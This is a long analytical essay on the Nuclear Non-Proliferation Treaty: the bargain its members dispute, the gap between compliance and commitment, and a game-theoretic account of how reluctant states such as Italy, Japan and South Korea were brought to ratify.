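# Compliance and Commitment in Non-Proliferation Treaties Whose Bargain Members Dispute

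## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bargain its members dispute

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Some 190 governments now take part, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Its members fall into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promise never to have nuclear weapons. Governments in the larger class were already objecting to these terms during the drafting, but most joined anyway.

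### Two classes of members

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and any other state must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A country that built its first bomb later must therefore give it up to join, as South Africa did.

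Article I commits the five nuclear-weapon states not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them. The article does not stop the five from building more for themselves. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs them. They cover the nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, in all of a country's peaceful nuclear work, and a voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol gives the agency wider access. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards.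 Article III does bar every member, including those five, from exporting nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

Article IV recognizes every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as the member respects Articles I and II. The more advanced members promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with particular regard to developing countries.

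Article VI is a single sentence in which every member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

The clauses on timing show how differently these duties bind. Article II applies from the day a state becomes a member. Under Article III, a state that joins now must open talks on its safeguards agreement no later than the day it deposits its papers, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. For the founding members, talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty taking effect. Article VI requires negotiation but sets no timetable and provides for no inspector or penalty, so the talks can continue for a long time.

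Some small states have been very late with their safeguards agreements. The United States (2026), in its opening statement to that year's review conference, the periodic meeting at which members assess the treaty, congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force, decades after both had joined, and said it hoped Equatorial Guinea would follow. Still, other members can point to a missed safeguards deadline, which they cannot do under Article VI because it sets no deadline.

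The treaty's disarmament obligation was deliberately vague. Kutchesfahani (2018) recounts in *The NPT at 50* that India and Sweden wanted a package tying non-proliferation to other measures, including a freeze on the production of nuclear weapons, while Romania wanted specific disarmament measures from the nuclear-weapon states. Washington and Moscow rejected both proposals. Mexico then proposed a duty to negotiate in good faith, which was included in the treaty. Kutchesfahani thinks the treaty might never have been finished had the non-nuclear states insisted on more. This is probably right, since most of the nuclear powers had flatly rejected any time limit.

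The dissatisfied members cannot easily add a deadline to Article VI now. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five can therefore block a deadline indefinitely. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, lists the near impossibility of amendment among the treaty's internal weaknesses.

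### The exchange as each side describes it

Non-nuclear-weapon states usually describe the treaty as a trade in which they gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and, in time, disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. Indonesia presented this view to the 2026 review conference on behalf of a large group of mostly developing countries, in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). The statement describes the treaty's purpose as both disarming the nuclear-weapon states and stopping others from arming, and argues that the long failure to disarm is straining "the grand bargain on which the Treaty was premised". Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also uses the phrase "grand bargain" in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026),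 where he describes it as other states forgoing nuclear forces if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. That "if" makes the promise in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons conditional, but Article II itself contains no condition.

The UN General Assembly declared in its 1968 text commending the treaty that measures to end the arms race and bring about disarmament must follow "as soon as possible". This is early support for reading the two promises together.

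American officials have tended to weigh the exchange differently. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1611th Meeting* (1968), the US delegate, William Foster, described a balance between limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and sharing the benefits of nuclear energy. He did not include disarmament in that balance, but raised it later in the speech as an obligation under Article VI to make progress on arms control "when it can be made".

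Nearly sixty years on, the emphasis is much the same. Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state who spoke on disarmament (2026), called Article VI unambiguous and said that it obliges all parties to negotiate, clearly implying that Russia and China were the ones falling short. According to an opinion article in InDepthNews (2026), the US closing statement included the line "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". The writer thought this callous. Kutchesfahani, who is sympathetic to the treaty and wants nuclear weapons eliminated, had made the same observation about its name eight years earlier.

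The wording helps each side a little. Yeaw is right that Article VI binds "each of the Parties". But states without warheads have none to cut, so although all members share the duty, in practice it falls mostly on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Campaigners also cite a 1996 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. In the *NGO Statement* (2026), European partners of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) take it to mean that states must achieve disarmament as well as negotiate about it. The opinion is not binding, and it set no date either.

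### Four complaints

The complaints come largely from members who value the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement calls it a cornerstone. New Zealand, a long-standing critic of nuclear weapons, told the 2026 conference that the treaty had been "enormously successful" before turning to the challenges it faces (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026).

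Members' oldest and loudest complaint about the treaty is that disarmament has been slow. In 1968 Argentina's ambassador to the UN, José María Ruda, called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". That November, Brazil's delegate, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, made nearly the same point to the General Assembly's First Committee, saying that the international disarmament committee had worked quickly only when its aim was to disarm nations that were already disarmed. The treaty dealt with "horizontal" proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states, but not with "vertical" proliferation, the growth of the superpowers' stockpiles. Castro took the treaty's initial term of twenty-five years as an admission that the weapons would still exist at the end of it.

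The Non-Aligned states now want benchmarks and deadlines, along with regular reports from each nuclear-weapon state giving comparable figures for its warheads, delivery vehicles and military stocks of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode). Article III already requires roughly this kind of accounting from the treaty's other members.

Restrictions on technology matter to fewer states, but matter a great deal to them. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, so any check on making bomb material also burdens fuel production. Castro told the committee that Brazil had renounced nuclear weapons but was "not prepared to renounce the benefits of science, progress and technology". Argentina held much the same view, and neither country joined the treaty until the 1990s.

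In *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (1999), Julio Carasales, a retired Argentine ambassador, explains why Argentina refused to sign. Most countries that signed gave up nothing they could have used, whereas Argentina had a young and ambitious nuclear industry and wanted to master the whole fuel cycle without depending on foreign suppliers. It accepted inspectors at plants built with foreign help but refused them at plants it had built alone, partly from pride and partly for fear of losing commercial secrets. Refusing inspections also helped it bargain. When a supplier hesitated to sell, Argentine negotiators could say that their country would otherwise build the item itself, without inspections, and Carasales reports that this frequently worked.

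In 1968 Foster answered by listing the nuclear reactors, fuel and technical help that the United States provided under agreements with thirty-three countries, and its arrangements to supply up to 527,000 kilograms of enriched uranium. This help is hard to describe as one side of a trade, because much of it was older than the treaty, and one of the countries due to receive the uranium was India, which never joined.

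The security grievance is that non-nuclear states asked throughout the negotiations for two kinds of assurance and, as Kutchesfahani notes, the treaty has no article on either. A positive assurance would commit others to come to their aid if they were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, and a negative one would commit nuclear-armed states not to use such weapons against them. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom instead offered assurances through the UN Security Council, in Resolution 255 of 1968. Brazil abstained, and Castro called it "entirely unrealistic" to think that the resolution had settled the question.

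Foster replied that no responsible government could bind itself to go to war automatically in circumstances it could not foresee, and that such a pledge would not be believable anyway. This is a decent argument against positive guarantees but a much weaker one against negative guarantees, which ask a state only to refrain from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned states still want a universal and legally binding version of the negative guarantees. The 2026 conference opened during a war that made the issue more pressing. The Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon* records that some delegations noted that the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, had attacked Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Others called on Iran to meet its own obligations.

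The remaining complaint is about the states that never signed. Israel, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, but they have not broken the treaty because they never joined it. Members that did make promises under it have to live beside them. Potter counts the apparent rewards to states outside the treaty among the threats to it. The export rule covers outsiders only in part, because it requires safeguards on the material a member supplies but not on what the buyer makes on its own. The 1967 cut-off leaves little room for compromise, since India or Pakistan could join only by disarming.

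Governments often press several of these grievances at once. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers*, a list of documents that governments filed ahead of the 2026 conference, includes four Iranian papers, on nuclear disarmament, the Article IV right to nuclear energy, security assurances, and a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, where Israel is the only state that has them. By the American account, the IAEA has twice found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran may therefore have reasons to change the subject, but its complaints can still be sound.

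### The nuclear-weapon states' reply

The nuclear-weapon states' strongest evidence of disarmament is the fall in warhead numbers. The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), and 12,187 at the start of 2026. Nearly all of this 83 per cent fall was in American and Russian weapons. Yeaw made the same case for the United States alone, citing the elimination of thousands of weapons since the 1990s and a halt to the production of fissile material for new ones.

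The figures are good, but they are weaker evidence for the treaty than they seem. The number of warheads peaked sixteen years after the treaty took effect. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the cut came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads that they retired earlier. The number available for use is rising again, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the increase during 2025 at roughly 130. The estimates for each country come from SIPRI (2026). Outsiders have to infer many of them because most of these governments publish little or nothing.

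| State | Standing under the NPT | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | All warheads, including retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | 225 | 225 |
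| India | Never joined | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

A second defence is that the inequality is worth having. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay hostile to the whole arrangement, gives a fair summary of the version that the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye set out in 1986. Nye argued that unequal possession of nuclear weapons can be morally acceptable if the weapons serve only self-defence, their owners take special care to reduce the risk of use, the resulting order protects the independence of other states, and the owners take steps to rely on the weapons less. He thought that more nuclear states, or a sudden attempt at total disarmament, would make nuclear war more likely.

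The essay argues that the treaty became a game "rigged" to keep the non-nuclear states subordinate. But it concedes that neither superpower could have disarmed during the Cold War without a body able to verify and enforce the other's disarmament, and no such body was in prospect. Nye's defence seems harder to sustain on its own terms. His last condition was that states should rely less on nuclear weapons, and SIPRI reports that they are relying on them more, after decades of efforts to reduce their role.

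### Compliance and commitment

A government can think the treaty's bargain unfair and still keep every promise it made under it. Compliance means acting as a treaty requires, whatever the reason. Commitment means being willing to keep an obligation even when breaking it would be to the government's advantage.

When a country with no reactors, no uranium industry and no enemy within reach complies with Article II, its compliance does not show what its government would do if a neighbour built a bomb and a supplier offered it the means to build one too. The treaty probably has many such members. Potter reports a statistical study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of when states joined between 1968 and 2000. It found that states with safe surroundings, or with little prospect of being able to build a weapon, joined relatively quickly, while those with more to give up took longer. A state's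 compliance cost is what it gives up by keeping the obligation, and its commitment becomes visible only where that cost is high.

Real cases are harder to interpret. Switzerland signed the treaty in 1969, noting that it would wait for others to ratify first, and ratified in 1977, by which time 99 states had done so. Kutchesfahani takes this as evidence that the growing norm against nuclear weapons had persuaded the Swiss. The same dates would also fit a government that wanted to keep its options open until it saw what other states did.

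Argentina did not join the treaty until 1995, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, yet Carasales insists that it never set out to build a weapon while it refused to join. If so, Argentina kept to the central rule of a treaty it had rejected. But Carasales was defending a policy he had helped to represent abroad, and for most of those years Argentina did not let inspectors into the plants it had built alone, so other governments had little more than its word for it.

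## How reluctant states were brought into the treaty

Most governments gave up little by joining the NPT, but it is harder to explain why states with a dangerous neighbour, an ambitious nuclear industry, or both also joined. Much of the recent archival work emphasises causes other than the treaty's bargain, which is the usual explanation. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, discuss a set of these studies and doubt that a "grand bargain" accounts for much. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop friends as well as enemies from getting the bomb. Besides the treaty, they used the threat of sanctions and the nuclear umbrella, a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary.

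### The price of joining

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the treaty as a contract in which a group of nuclear-armed founders wants to buy every other state's right to build the bomb as cheaply as it can. Each of the other states has one local rival. If neither arms, both get 0. If both arm, each spends c on weapons and gains no advantage, so each gets −c. If only one arms, it gets z − c and its rival gets −z. Here z measures how intense the rivalry is and is also the state's compliance cost.

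The founders can offer a reward, a, for joining, such as access to reactors and fuel. They can also threaten a penalty, d, for staying out, such as a refusal to sell nuclear material, and a penalty, s, for joining and then cheating. Inspectors fail to detect cheating with probability q.

Suppose the rival has already joined and disarmed. A state that stays out and arms gets z − c − d, and a state that joins and keeps its word gets a. It will join if

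a ≥ z − c − d.

If the rival arms instead, joining yields a − z and staying out yields −c − d, and the condition is the same.

Keeping the promise is a separate decision. A cheat gains z − c from its weapons. With probability q it also keeps the reward, and with probability 1 − q it loses the reward and suffers s. Honesty pays at least as well if

a ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q) − s.

Founders who want to offer no more than they must will meet both conditions exactly. The table shows three states from different rivalries, with z = 3, 4 and 8. It assumes that weapons cost c = 2 and that inspectors miss half of all cheats, so q = 0.5. The last row shows the third state again under a harsher penalty for staying out.

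| Rivalry z | Penalty for staying out d | Reward needed a | Penalty for cheating needed s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A single treaty has to offer every state the same terms. To bring in the state with a rivalry of 8, it must give all three states 5 each, for a total of 15. Deals tailored to each state would give them 0, 1 and 5, for a total of 6. The extra 9 goes to states that would have joined for less.

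But the founders also have to negotiate each deal. If each negotiation costs them T, the uniform treaty costs 15 + T and the three tailored deals cost 6 + 3T, so the tailored deals are cheaper than the uniform treaty when T is below 4.5. The founders could also combine the two, with a treaty that pays everyone 1 and a side deal that gives the most reluctant state another 4. This costs 7 + 2T, which is the cheapest of the three arrangements when T is between 1 and 8.

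Verdier's main result, in simplified form, is that states that lose little by complying should join on the strength of the treaty alone, while those that lose a moderate amount should also get a private reward. Some states will want more than their disarmament is worth to the founders. For example, a state with a rivalry of 20 would want a reward of 17, and if its disarmament is worth only 10 to the founders, they do better to leave it out. They still have to punish it for staying out, because the threat of punishment reduces the rewards that other states demand.

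### Why a state pushed in needs more policing

Threats can replace some of the reward. When d rises from 1 to 3, the reward that the most reluctant state needs falls from 5 to 3, but the penalty for cheating has to rise from 7 to 9.

A state that joins under threat has less to lose if inspectors catch it cheating than one that joins for a large reward, so the penalty for cheating has to be heavier. If the founders leave that penalty at 7, honesty is worth 3 to the threatened state. Cheating is worth 4, which is 6 from the weapons, plus an even chance of keeping the reward of 3, minus an even chance of suffering the penalty of 7. The state therefore joins to escape the penalty for staying out, and then cheats. Verdier adds that harsher threats against outsiders also draw in states with stronger rivalries, which are more tempted to cheat in any case.

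The arithmetic depends on several strong assumptions. Each extra unit of penalty threatened against outsiders (d) saves the founders one unit of reward but obliges them to threaten cheats with one more unit of penalty (s). If the two extra threats together cost less than the unit of reward, the founders should threaten more until they pay no rewards. If they cost more, the founders should stop threatening outsiders. The founders can combine rewards with both threats only when 1 = δ + σ, where 1 is the cost of a unit of reward, δ the cost of threatening outsiders with a unit of penalty, and σ the cost of threatening cheats with one.

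Verdier concedes that this is a knife-edge condition and suggests that it reflects the unresolved debate over whether carrots or sticks work better. This defence is weak, because a debate between interest groups does not make the costs equal. But states would still be sorted into treaty, side deal and exclusion without the condition, as long as deals cost something to make and a treaty cannot vary its terms.

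The assumption of complete information, that everyone knows each state's z and c, is more worrying. Real governments hide both, and a government that expects the reward to rise with its reluctance has good reason to seem more reluctant than it is. Argentina's negotiators did something like this when they told suppliers that their country could build the equipment at home. The model also assumes that the founders' promises are believable, that the founders act as one, and that no state has two rivals, although Chile, for example, had to worry about both Brazil and Argentina. It leaves out the disarmament promise.

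### What the ratification dates show

If the model is roughly right, states with bitter rivalries should have joined late and states with a superpower's protection should have joined early. Verdier tested this on 157 countries other than the five nuclear-weapon states. Of these, 151 had ratified by 2002, when the study period ended. Verdier used a Cox hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a country still outside the treaty ratifies in a given year.

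| Factor | Change in the yearly chance of ratifying |
|---|---|
| An enduring military rivalry with another state | −41% |
| A formal defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| Income per head one standard deviation above the average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above the average | −23% |
| US aid per head one standard deviation above the average | +4% |
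| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

The first two rows match the model's predictions, as do the rows on income and population, since a large, rich country can more easily afford a weapons programme. The number of states that had already joined made no noticeable difference in this version of the test, which is weak evidence against attributing late ratifications such as Switzerland's to a growing norm.

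The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. In the first version of the test, neither rivalry nor protection had a statistically significant effect. The effects appeared only after Verdier added a separate term for the Rio Pact, the defence treaty that links the United States with much of Latin America. When the two estimates are combined, Pact members were about a quarter less likely to ratify in a given year than countries with no guarantee, even though they had one from the United States. Verdier's only explanation is a "love-hate relation" between the United States and the region. Brazil and Argentina, both Pact members, had explained their own reluctance at length in 1968 in terms of technology and equality.

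It is also doubtful that NATO's protection should count as a bilateral inducement, as it does in the test. NATO is nearly twenty years older than the NPT, so the guarantee can't have begun as a reward for joining. It may instead have reduced the allies' need for a bomb, which would mean a lower z in the model, though the dates don't rule out that it later became an inducement.

Verdier also looked at what happened when the founders' threats weakened. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales, but they soon quarrelled and the group did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, the yearly chance of ratifying was half what it was before and after. Under the model, the founders would have raised the rewards to compensate, but the superpowers did not. The drop in ratifications fits the theory, though the later rise was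 partly due to the end of the Cold War as well as to tighter export rules.

### Mexico and Sweden

Verdier's examples of states that would have settled for less than the treaty offered include Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco. They were at peace with their neighbours and had no great ambitions in nuclear energy. Joining gave them American fuel for the research reactors they had or were planning, and they ratified quickly. Mexico also wanted a duty to negotiate on disarmament, which it had proposed and which became Article VI, but Verdier's model does not include this kind of reward.

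Sweden had much more to give up. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said it had no wish to do so, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb. He hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice. Verdier treats Sweden as a case where the treaty's own terms were just enough to bring a state in.

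They were enough for a reason that fits poorly with the equations. In the model, what a state must be given to join is z − c − d, whatever its rival does. What Erlander required plainly depended on the West Germans, and Sweden gained more from their signature than from any reactor. Verdier partly acknowledges this by including a measure of whether a country's neighbours had ratified. Neighbours' ratification raised a country's chance of ratifying, but the effect was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level.

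### Signing early and ratifying late

West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969 and ratified it five and a half years later. A state signals its intention to join by signing, but the treaty binds it fully only after it deposits its ratification. Between the two steps, a government had time to bargain, having already shown its good intentions.

In a note handed over at the signing, published in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), West Germany announced that it would not ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA agreed on how their inspections would fit together. Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, already had its own inspectors. West Germany also stated its understanding that NATO would continue to ensure its security. Secretary of State William Rogers reaffirmed the American guarantee on the day of the signing, according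 to the summary of the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969). The inspection agreement followed in 1973.

West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975 (United Nations, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1976). *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses declassified telegrams to show that they did not all reach ratification in the same way. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Italy had not, and its government began to hesitate after the test.

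Until India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States had hardly pushed anyone to join the treaty. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered that there should be no arm-twisting over ratification, and Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, thought this would help the Germans. Five days after the test, Kissinger passed on Nixon's order to review the policy. Officials were still arguing over it in August 1974, when Fred Ikle, who ran the US arms control agency, tried to persuade a sceptical Kissinger that some countries were close to a decision and that making nuclear deliveries "contingent on membership" might lead them to join. Ikle had Italy and Japan in mind.

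Italy was short of oil after the 1973 embargo and wanted American credit to build four nuclear power plants. Ikle warned an Italian diplomat that relations over credit and nuclear cooperation could deteriorate if Italy did not ratify. Canada, which had supplied the reactor in which India made its plutonium, was blunter. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau went to Rome in March 1975 and promised only that Canada would consider Italy's request for uranium once Italy had ratified.

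Italy asked for a waiver that would let it have the European inspection agreement, and the fuel that depended on it, without joining the treaty. Its partners refused. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April, and Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" uranium deliveries on ratification.

The two senior Italian diplomats who most opposed the treaty never changed their minds. In the American ambassador's view, the pressure made their political superiors aware of the consequences of further delay. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog 2025) sorts scholars' explanations into national security, outside pressure, norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. Explaining Italy's decision to join requires at least three of these. A model that treats each state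 as a single player with one set of terms for joining cannot represent a disagreement inside a foreign ministry.

### Japan and the founder who changed his mind

Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in June 1976. Declassified records from the years between undermine one of Verdier's assumptions. A founder that values non-proliferation more should bring in more states, but Verdier did not test this, seeing no reason for the superpowers' valuation to have changed. O'Mahoney shows that the American valuation did change.

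In January 1972 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked Nixon whether Japan should ratify the treaty. Nixon replied that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", meaning China, and then asked Sato to forget the remark. In February 1973 Kissinger told Sato that this was still the policy and to ignore anyone who said otherwise, presumably the State Department. The story spread in Tokyo, and by 1974 the treaty's Japanese opponents were arguing that Washington did not want Japan to join.

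They also pointed out that India had just shown that the barrier could fail, and that in June 1974 the United States had announced plans to supply reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty. If countries outside the treaty could get American reactors, Japan did not need to join to get them. Sato's successor, Kakuei Tanaka, said publicly that the whole question was being reconsidered.

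The United States then had to undo the effects of its earlier actions. It attached tougher conditions to the Middle East sales, including inspection of every nuclear plant in the buyer's country, and Israel backed away. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, sent word that Washington did want ratification, and later that it would simplify nuclear exports to Japan. The new suppliers' group first met in London in November 1975, and Japanese industry concluded that its fuel depended on the treaty. Japan's main concern throughout was civilian energy, so the pressure added to an existing worry.

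Some earlier research found that treaty members did no better than outsiders at getting nuclear help, which would make such help a poor inducement to join. O'Mahoney answers that a successful threat to cut off supplies never has to be carried out. Italy and Japan ratified and kept their supplies, so a count of who received what would miss the threat. The point is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test without the telegrams.

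### South Korea

President Park Chung Hee began looking for a way to get nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, as American troops withdrew from Asia. The standard account is that the United States made him join the treaty. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) still gives roughly this account, and says Washington used its technical cooperation as leverage.

Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, found in Korean and Canadian archives that the decisive demand came from Canada. South Korea wanted to buy a heavy-water power reactor and a smaller research reactor from Canada, which in January 1975 made ratifying the treaty a condition of the sale. Three days after Canada warned that it would reconsider the sale, Korean ministers met and recommended that President Park accept, and he formally approved on 7 March. The US Senate resolution that many scholars have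 credited with forcing Park to accept, which held up a loan for another reactor, came too late to explain his decision. A senator introduced it on the day of Park's formal approval, and O'Mahoney adds that a Canadian diplomat in Seoul had learned of the decision on 26 February. South Korea ratified the treaty that April.

Verdier cites South Korea as a state that the United States got to join the treaty by blocking its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. By Jang's account, Washington began to press South Korea over the plant only in the summer of 1975, after it had joined. The American threat should therefore be classed as a penalty for cheating, and the Canadian threat as pressure to join.

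The case fits the model quite well once each threat is matched to its effect. Canada pushed South Korea into the treaty, and the weapons programme continued for more than a year and a half, until American threats and a lack of technical progress ended it in December 1976. The case also fits the warning about complete information, since US intelligence agencies did not conclude that South Korea had a weapons programme until late February 1975, by which time its government had all but decided to ratify.

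Canada's reward for joining also made weapons cheaper to build, a flaw that the model cannot represent. Park's government had chosen plutonium as its route to a bomb, and heavy-water reactors were attractive partly because their spent fuel suits that purpose. In the worked example, suppose the reward cuts the cost of weapons from 2 to 1 for the state with a rivalry of 8. With d at 1, the reward it needs rises from 5 to 6 and the penalty for cheating from 7 to 8. Canada saw part of the danger. After the Indian test, it separated the research reactor from the sale, and its officials thought that reactor was unlikely to be sold later.

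In *Non-Proliferation as a Strategic Imperative*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy leaders, South Korea's foreign minister writes that abandoning the treaty would mean "becoming another North Korea".

### Egypt and Ukraine

Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1981. Verdier argues that without American diplomacy, Egypt would have pursued the bomb. That diplomacy included passing on the reassurance that Israel "will not introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. If that reassurance was a reward, it was a small one, since it limited neither Israel's programme nor its freedom to stay outside the treaty.

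Gibbons (2022), in *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, also gives American influence most of the credit for bringing Egypt, Japan, Indonesia and Cuba into the treaty. But the book that contains this chapter, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, groups states by how closely they are tied to the United States, whereas Verdier groups them by how dangerous their region is. In the book's account, ordinary diplomacy should be enough for close partners, holdouts need high-level attention and inducements, and antagonists may face coercion. Japan is hard to explain this way. It was about as close a partner as the United States had, yet bringing it into the treaty took six years, a threat to its fuel supply and a reversal by Kissinger.

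When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. Verdier credits American mediation and money with bringing all three into the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. Ukraine joined in December 1994, the day the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect its borders and not to use force against it.

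Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine on a far larger scale in 2022. The model assumes that founders' promises are believable when made, and it has no later stage in which founders break them. A state that hands over its weapons gives up its bargaining power at once, but it needs the promised security every year afterwards. Verdier does discuss broken guarantees elsewhere, and blames Moscow's withdrawal of its security assurances around 1991 for speeding up the nuclear programmes of North Korea, Iraq and Iran, all of them treaty members. The claim is weakest for Iraq, whose secret programme Verdier also traces to Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981.

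### The exemption for India

The founders failed to bring in India, which asked for disarmament in return for its signature. Verdier points out that the superpowers refused because their guarantees to allies depended on nuclear weapons, so serious disarmament would have reopened the question of whether those allies needed weapons of their own. This finding is uncomfortable for members who joined expecting disarmament, because it means that the side deals that brought states into the treaty also gave the founders a reason not to carry out Article VI.

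The model implies that a state left out for this reason should be penalized for staying out. The penalties were inconsistent from the start. President Jimmy Carter's administration exempted India from sanctions, and the United States kept up military aid to Pakistan until 1990, under Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush. Both decisions had to do with Iran and Afghanistan. From 1992, however, the suppliers' group required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, which shut India out of most of the trade.

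Exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its requirement for IAEA inspection of all nuclear facilities, and Congress approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with India. India placed its civil reactors under IAEA inspection but kept its weapons programme outside it. The exemption gave India much of the nuclear trade that members enjoy.

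Cirincione (2006), then director for non-proliferation at the Carnegie Endowment, objected to the US-India nuclear deal while it was still under negotiation. He argued that the United States was trying to restrain Iran with "the very treaty it has just weakened". He thought a better deal was possible if India promised to stop producing material for bombs, as most nuclear-armed states had. India made no such promise, and its arsenal has kept growing. The Stimson Center recalls that Americans argued in 2008 over whether India "had it easy" compared with other latecomers to the bomb, and that the argument resumed when India sought membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

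The reward a state needs to join depends on how it believes outsiders are treated. If weapons cost 2 and the penalty for staying out is 1, a state with a rivalry of 4 needs a reward of 1. If it comes to believe that outsiders escape the penalty, it needs 2. If it believes that they also receive a reward of 1, it needs 3, and a treaty offering 1 is no longer enough to keep it in. Japanese officials reasoned much like this in 1974, when they heard about the reactors for Egypt and Israel.

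The damage from India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules depends on how many governments expect the same treatment, and few had grounds to. India had a vast market and growing strategic value to Washington as a counterweight to China, and Pakistan got no similar exemption. No member left the treaty over India's exemption. But South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs to join the treaty, now had access to nuclear trade on much the same terms as India, which was still building bombs.

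## How members limit what they commit to

States that join the NPT have considerable control over how much they commit to. Ordinary safeguards are compulsory, but each member decides whether to accept stricter inspections, and members may build plants that can make bomb material if they use them for peaceful purposes. A government that wants to commit to as little as possible can, without breaking any rules, refuse the optional inspections, stay close to being able to build a bomb, and attach conditions to any new duty.

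### What the Additional Protocol adds

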